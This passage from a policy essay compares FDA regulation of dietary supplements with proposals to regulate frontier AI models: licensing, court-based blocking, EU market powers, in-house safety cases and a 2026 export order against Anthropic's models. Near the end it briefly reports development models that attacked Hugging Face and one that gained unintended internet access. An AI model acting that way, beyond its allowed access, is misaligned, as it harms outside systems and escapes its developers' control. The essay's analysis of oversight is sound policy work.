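- It replies that the substance does not meet the legal definition of a dietary ingredient or supplement.

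In fiscal 2019, the FDA acknowledged 19 of 40 notices without objection, a higher share than its historical average, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FDA acknowledges nearly half of dietary ingredient notices* (2020). So the agency often finds something wrong when companies do file.

An FDA objection does not itself ban an ingredient, so if the company sells it anyway, the agency has to act against it as it would against any other adulterated supplement. This is easier than it was with ephedra, because a new ingredient also counts as adulterated if there is too little information to give reasonable assurance of its safety. But several industry lawyers told Natural Products Insider (2016) that they knew of no lawsuit in which the FDA had tried to remove an ingredient after objecting to a notice. Perhaps companies usually back down, or the agency rarely follows up.

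The notice requirement has been most useful against a company that ignored it. Because the maker of OxyElite Pro had not filed a notice for aegeline, the FDA could act quickly against the product, though people were already ill by then.

The FDA now receives 40 to 50 notices a year, down from a peak of almost 100 in 2017. It estimated in 2016 that companies launch about 5,560 supplements a year, according to yumda's *FDA Draft Guidance On Premarket Safety Notifications For Dietary Supplements*, so it receives less than one notice for every hundred new products. Most of those products contain only old ingredients and do not need a notice. In 2019 Steven Tave, then head of the FDA's supplement office, assumed that 10% of the 46,000 products launched since 1994 had needed one. On that assumption, the FDA should have received 4,600 notices, but it had received only about 1,100, so more than three-quarters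 were missing.

Long (2024) reports in *Number of unfiled NDIs is hard to pin down in supplement sector* that the Council for Responsible Nutrition asked the FDA to withdraw this estimate. The trade group has a point, since the 10% was an assumption. Tave also compared the number of products with the number of notices, and one notice can cover an ingredient used in several products. If each notice covered four products, 1,100 notices would have been nearly enough. But Robert Durkin, a former deputy director of the office, told Long that he thought the true number of missing notices was probably higher.

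Nobody can settle the argument because the FDA has no complete list of supplements and, according to its *New Dietary Ingredients in Dietary Supplements*, there is "no authoritative list" of the ingredients on sale before the 1994 cutoff. Each company decides for itself whether its ingredient is old. Companies also seem to neglect simpler paperwork, such as structure/function claim notices. Welch's office checked the firms in one month of export records and found that only 28% had sent the FDA any such notice in the previous ten years.

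Ephedra would not have needed a notice at all, because companies were selling it before October 1994.

In October 2026 the FDA published final guidance on the evidence a notice should contain, 15 years after its first draft. *NDI notifications* (Daniells, 2026) describes a flexible, case-by-case approach that accepts alternatives to traditional tests and suggests 25 years as a benchmark for a history of safe use. Clearer expectations may help companies that already mean to comply. But rare strokes could easily go unnoticed in 25 years of use without systematic records, as they could in ephedra's long use in Asian medicine.

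### Declaring an ingredient safe instead

McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA reprocesses the new dietary ingredient notification process* describes an exemption from the notice for ingredients already in the food supply in the same chemical form. Companies can get a new ingredient into food without FDA approval if it is "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. The legal standard is demanding, since qualified experts must generally agree that the intended use is safe, but in practice the company can choose the experts and reach its own conclusion without sending the file to FDA.

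A company could therefore declare a plant extract GRAS, sell it in a snack bar, and later put the same extract in capsules. The FDA might never hear about either product. The capsules could also contain far more of the extract than the snack bar, so the original safety conclusion might not apply to them.

The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), proposed on August 11, 2026, would make GRAS notices mandatory for human and animal food. One of the agency's reasons was tara flour, an ingredient in a frozen lentil dish that made hundreds of people ill in 2022. The FDA had learned of some risky ingredients only after they were on sale or had hurt someone.

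The proposal would still not require premarket approval. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains that the FDA would take up to 45 days to decide whether a notice was complete enough to file, then 180 days to evaluate it, with up to two 90-day extensions. The review could last 405 days, and the company could sell the ingredient throughout. For substances already on the market, companies could send basic facts about the substance and its uses instead of a full notice, and the FDA would publish a list of these substances.

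The penalty for not filing a GRAS notice would be weak. A missing notice would not by itself make a food illegal. The FDA would consider it when choosing which substances to review, but the agency can't prioritize a substance it doesn't know about. A missing new ingredient notice does make a supplement illegal, so companies would still have a reason to prefer the GRAS route.

Even this modest rule may not survive a lawsuit. In 2016 the FDA wrote that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require GRAS notices, and Arnall Golden Gregory, in *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026), expects challengers to cite those words against the agency. Public comments are due by December 9, 2026. If the FDA finished the rule in mid-2027, full notices for new substances would not become mandatory until early 2029.

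### Listing products or approving them

A product list is a less ambitious reform. The Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026 would require companies to send the FDA each product's name, ingredients, directions and label. Companies would not have to prove anything about safety, but the agency could find every product that contained a suspect ingredient.

Senator Dick Durbin has tried three times to pass such a law. According to NutraIngredients' *Mid-year 2026* (2026), the bill was still in committee in July. It will expire if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027, when Durbin retires. The Council for Responsible Nutrition supports the bill, while the Natural Products Association, a rival trade group, calls it a potential "litigation trap". That worry is understandable, since a searchable list would help private lawyers as well as inspectors, but it is a weak reason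 to keep the FDA from knowing what is on sale.

The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, went much further in July 2026, when it called on Congress to require FDA review and approval of supplements before sale (*ACP says underregulated dietary supplements endanger public health*, 2026). The requirement would also cover products already on the market, according to McEvoy's *The American College of Physicians Proposes Modernizing DSHEA Framework* (2026). The college also asked for more money for the FDA, stronger recall powers and a public database.

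The Council for Responsible Nutrition replied that the law already forbids hidden drugs and disease claims, so the FDA needs to enforce it better. The council is right about hidden drugs, since a seller who spikes capsules would also ignore an approval requirement. But better enforcement would not have addressed ephedra, which companies sold legally. Requiring approval would have made them prove that it was safe.

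Workload is a better objection to the physicians' plan. If each of the roughly 100,000 supplements on sale took one reviewer a week, the job would take more than 2,000 people a full year. The entire FDA had about 16,600 employees in February. Reviewing ingredients instead of products would greatly reduce the work, because thousands of products contain the same vitamins. The agency could also start with stimulants and concentrated extracts, where the case for requiring approval is strongest.

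### Who could stop an AI model

People who want an "FDA for AI" are usually thinking of the agency's drug reviews, not its supplement notices. Sam Altman made a similar proposal in 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities".

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, examined the analogy in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, but it concluded that review before sale is potentially the most powerful kind of regulation, because a company that wants to sell its product has every reason to cooperate. Fines are less effective when a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business. The institute also argued that drug approval produces knowledge, because companies must study their drugs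 in order to sell them.

A pending Senate bill on advanced models proposes licensing. Under a licensing system, the developer has to satisfy the government, which can stop a release by refusing a licence.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker alternative. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* describes the reaction. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence to test models, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

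That burden of proof is even heavier than DSHEA's, which the FDA took eleven years to meet for ephedra. A government lawyer would find it very hard to show that a catastrophe was imminent, particularly before release, when there may be no injuries to cite. The high standard protects developers from officials who act on a hunch or a grudge, but it would also make the power almost useless against a model that was only likely to hurt many people.

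Under European law, the developer of a very capable general-purpose model can launch it without permission but must assess and reduce its serious risks. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing a threshold for computing power used in training. Developers that signed the code of practice agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time of release.

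Since August 2, 2026, however, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and impose fines. It can demand access to a model and appoint outside experts to examine it. This is a stronger version of the supplement notice because the Commission can order a restriction itself, while the FDA usually has to persuade a company or a court. The Commission has barely used these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

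OpenAI uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company described them in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI itself decides whether to accept the arguments its staff make.

Other industries send safety cases to someone outside the company. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to have a regulator accept their safety case before running a platform. Even then, a safety case can become a formality. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, and an inquiry found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A company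 that has already announced a launch date would also be tempted to assume its product is safe.

| Design | Who must show what | To whom | Who can stop a sale or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dietary ingredient notice | The seller, that the product should be safe | FDA | Usually a court, if the FDA sues |
| Drug-style approval | The developer, that the product is safe and works for a stated use | An agency | The agency |
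| Senate licensing bill | The developer, that it qualifies for a licence | The federal government | The government |
| Anthropic's draft | The government, that a catastrophe is imminent | A court | The court |
| EU law | The developer, that it has assessed and reduced serious risks | The Commission | The Commission, by restricting market access |
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI's staff, that the model is safe enough for the next stage | OpenAI | OpenAI |

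### The order that took Mythos 5 offline

The US government has already stopped a model without using any of these proposed laws. On June 12, 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence before it sent either model to any other country or gave any "foreign person" access.

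Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and could not separate its foreign users from the rest in time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

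Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something others may still do without one. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

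The exact section is less certain. Just Security, writing before the letter became public, pointed to a power over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, from the small cybersecurity site HEAL Security, reports that the letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50. That section allows interim controls on emerging technologies, which would suit a general-purpose AI model better.

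Section 4817 also creates a process for several departments to identify such technologies together. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. Anthropic would have had trouble challenging him, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual court review of agency action.

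On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether, ending the episode after 18 days. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols for future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

No supplement regulator has moved this fast against a popular product. But the government published no standard that Anthropic had failed to meet. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to get around its models' safety controls, but it considered these workarounds minor and common to other companies' models. Even DSHEA's emergency power over supplements must be followed by a formal proceeding. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe models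 through a process set out in statute.

Export controls are also the wrong tool for most safety claims. If Anthropic had been able to limit the models to Americans, it could have kept selling them in the United States, no matter how dangerous they were to their users.

### A model has no single use

A drug reviewer can ask whether a pill lowers blood pressure in adults with high blood pressure, but there is no equally clear question to ask about a chatbot that writes code, helps with divorce papers and talks to lonely teenagers. AI Now considers this problem potentially intractable for general-purpose models, because a reviewer would have to identify every possible harm in advance. It thinks FDA-style review works best for particular applications, with developers of the underlying models providing documentation that reviewers can use.

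This is a strong objection to a single certificate that a model is "safe", but it does not rule out narrower approvals. The FDA approves drugs for stated uses even though doctors often prescribe them for others. A regulator could similarly require evidence before a company offers a chatbot as a therapist or advertises it as safe for teenagers, and leave its other uses alone. It could also test general models for a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking, which hardly depend on the product's stated purpose.

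Companies would probably adjust their wording, as supplement sellers do to avoid drug review. An AI company could drop the word "therapist", call its product a companion, and tell users in small print not to rely on it for their mental health. A regulator would therefore have to look at how people use the product as well as how the company describes it.

### Models that change, and harm before release

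AI models also change much faster than drugs. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November 9. If a review had started that June and taken the 405 days that the FDA could spend on a GRAS notice, it would end in July 2027, with at least two newer versions waiting. Developers might respond by releasing fewer, larger updates, which could also delay safety fixes.

Since 2022, medical device law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself, so the maker can update the software within agreed limits without a new application. This works well for a program that reads retinal photographs, because the maker can run the same test set after every update. It would work less well for a general model, where training that improves coding might also change how the model responds to a child. A regulator could still allow small changes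 and require a new review when scores on agreed tests changed by more than a set amount.

The 2026 break-ins raise a different problem because they happened during development and testing. OpenAI never meant to release one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only to sales would not have covered that model. Supplements have no real equivalent, because a capsule that stays in the laboratory does not hurt the public.

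Companies must test a new drug on people before they can sell it. Before starting those trials, a company must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days, and the agency can halt the trial. An AI law could require similar review before the riskiest experiments, such as giving a strong hacking model tools that might reach the internet. Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested in a 2023 paper on frontier regulation, which AI Now quotes, that the government might license development as well as deployment.

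OpenAI has adopted some controls of this kind voluntarily. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. However, OpenAI does not need outside approval to start its next experiment.

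### Delay, incumbents and staff

Every approval system delays good products along with bad ones. According to Axios, the loss of Mythos 5 weakened the cyber defences of some American allies. People would lose much more if a regulator delayed a model that could speed medical research. AI Now quotes two critics, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call licensing a "recipe for technological stagnation".

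The harm from a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. If a regulator holds an update for two months, most customers still have the previous version, so they lose only the improvement. That loss may be small if the update helps a chatbot write slightly better emails, and large if it helps find security flaws before criminals do. A deadline would also limit the harm. The supplement notice has a 75-day deadline, but once it passes, the company can start selling whether or not anyone has read its evidence. If an AI regulator had the same default, a developer could submit thousands of pages and release the update before anyone had finished reading them.

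Large companies may welcome approval rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Altman asked for licences, and Microsoft lobbied for them. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application. A fee that size would be trivial for OpenAI but could use up a start-up's seed funding. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by exempting small developers and less capable models, as California's incident-reporting law does.

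Fees create another problem, even for a regulator that treats every company equally. AI Now reports that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the drug companies that pay for its reviews, which gives them leverage over it. An AI agency could collect fees under a formula fixed by Congress, without negotiating with the companies, but its staff might still hope for jobs in the industry, where they could earn far more.

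Lack of expertise is probably the hardest of these objections to answer, because even developers cannot yet test reliably for rare or hidden misbehaviour. A government reviewer might approve a dangerous model, and the company could then advertise that approval. AI Now replies that regulators can develop the knowledge they need as they go, as the FDA did with drugs. That is plausible over decades, but it does not help much with a model due for release next month.

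The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise with Mythos 5 showed that governments can hire capable testers. But the exercise also affected outsiders, so a government that tests dangerous models will need safety rules for its own laboratories too.
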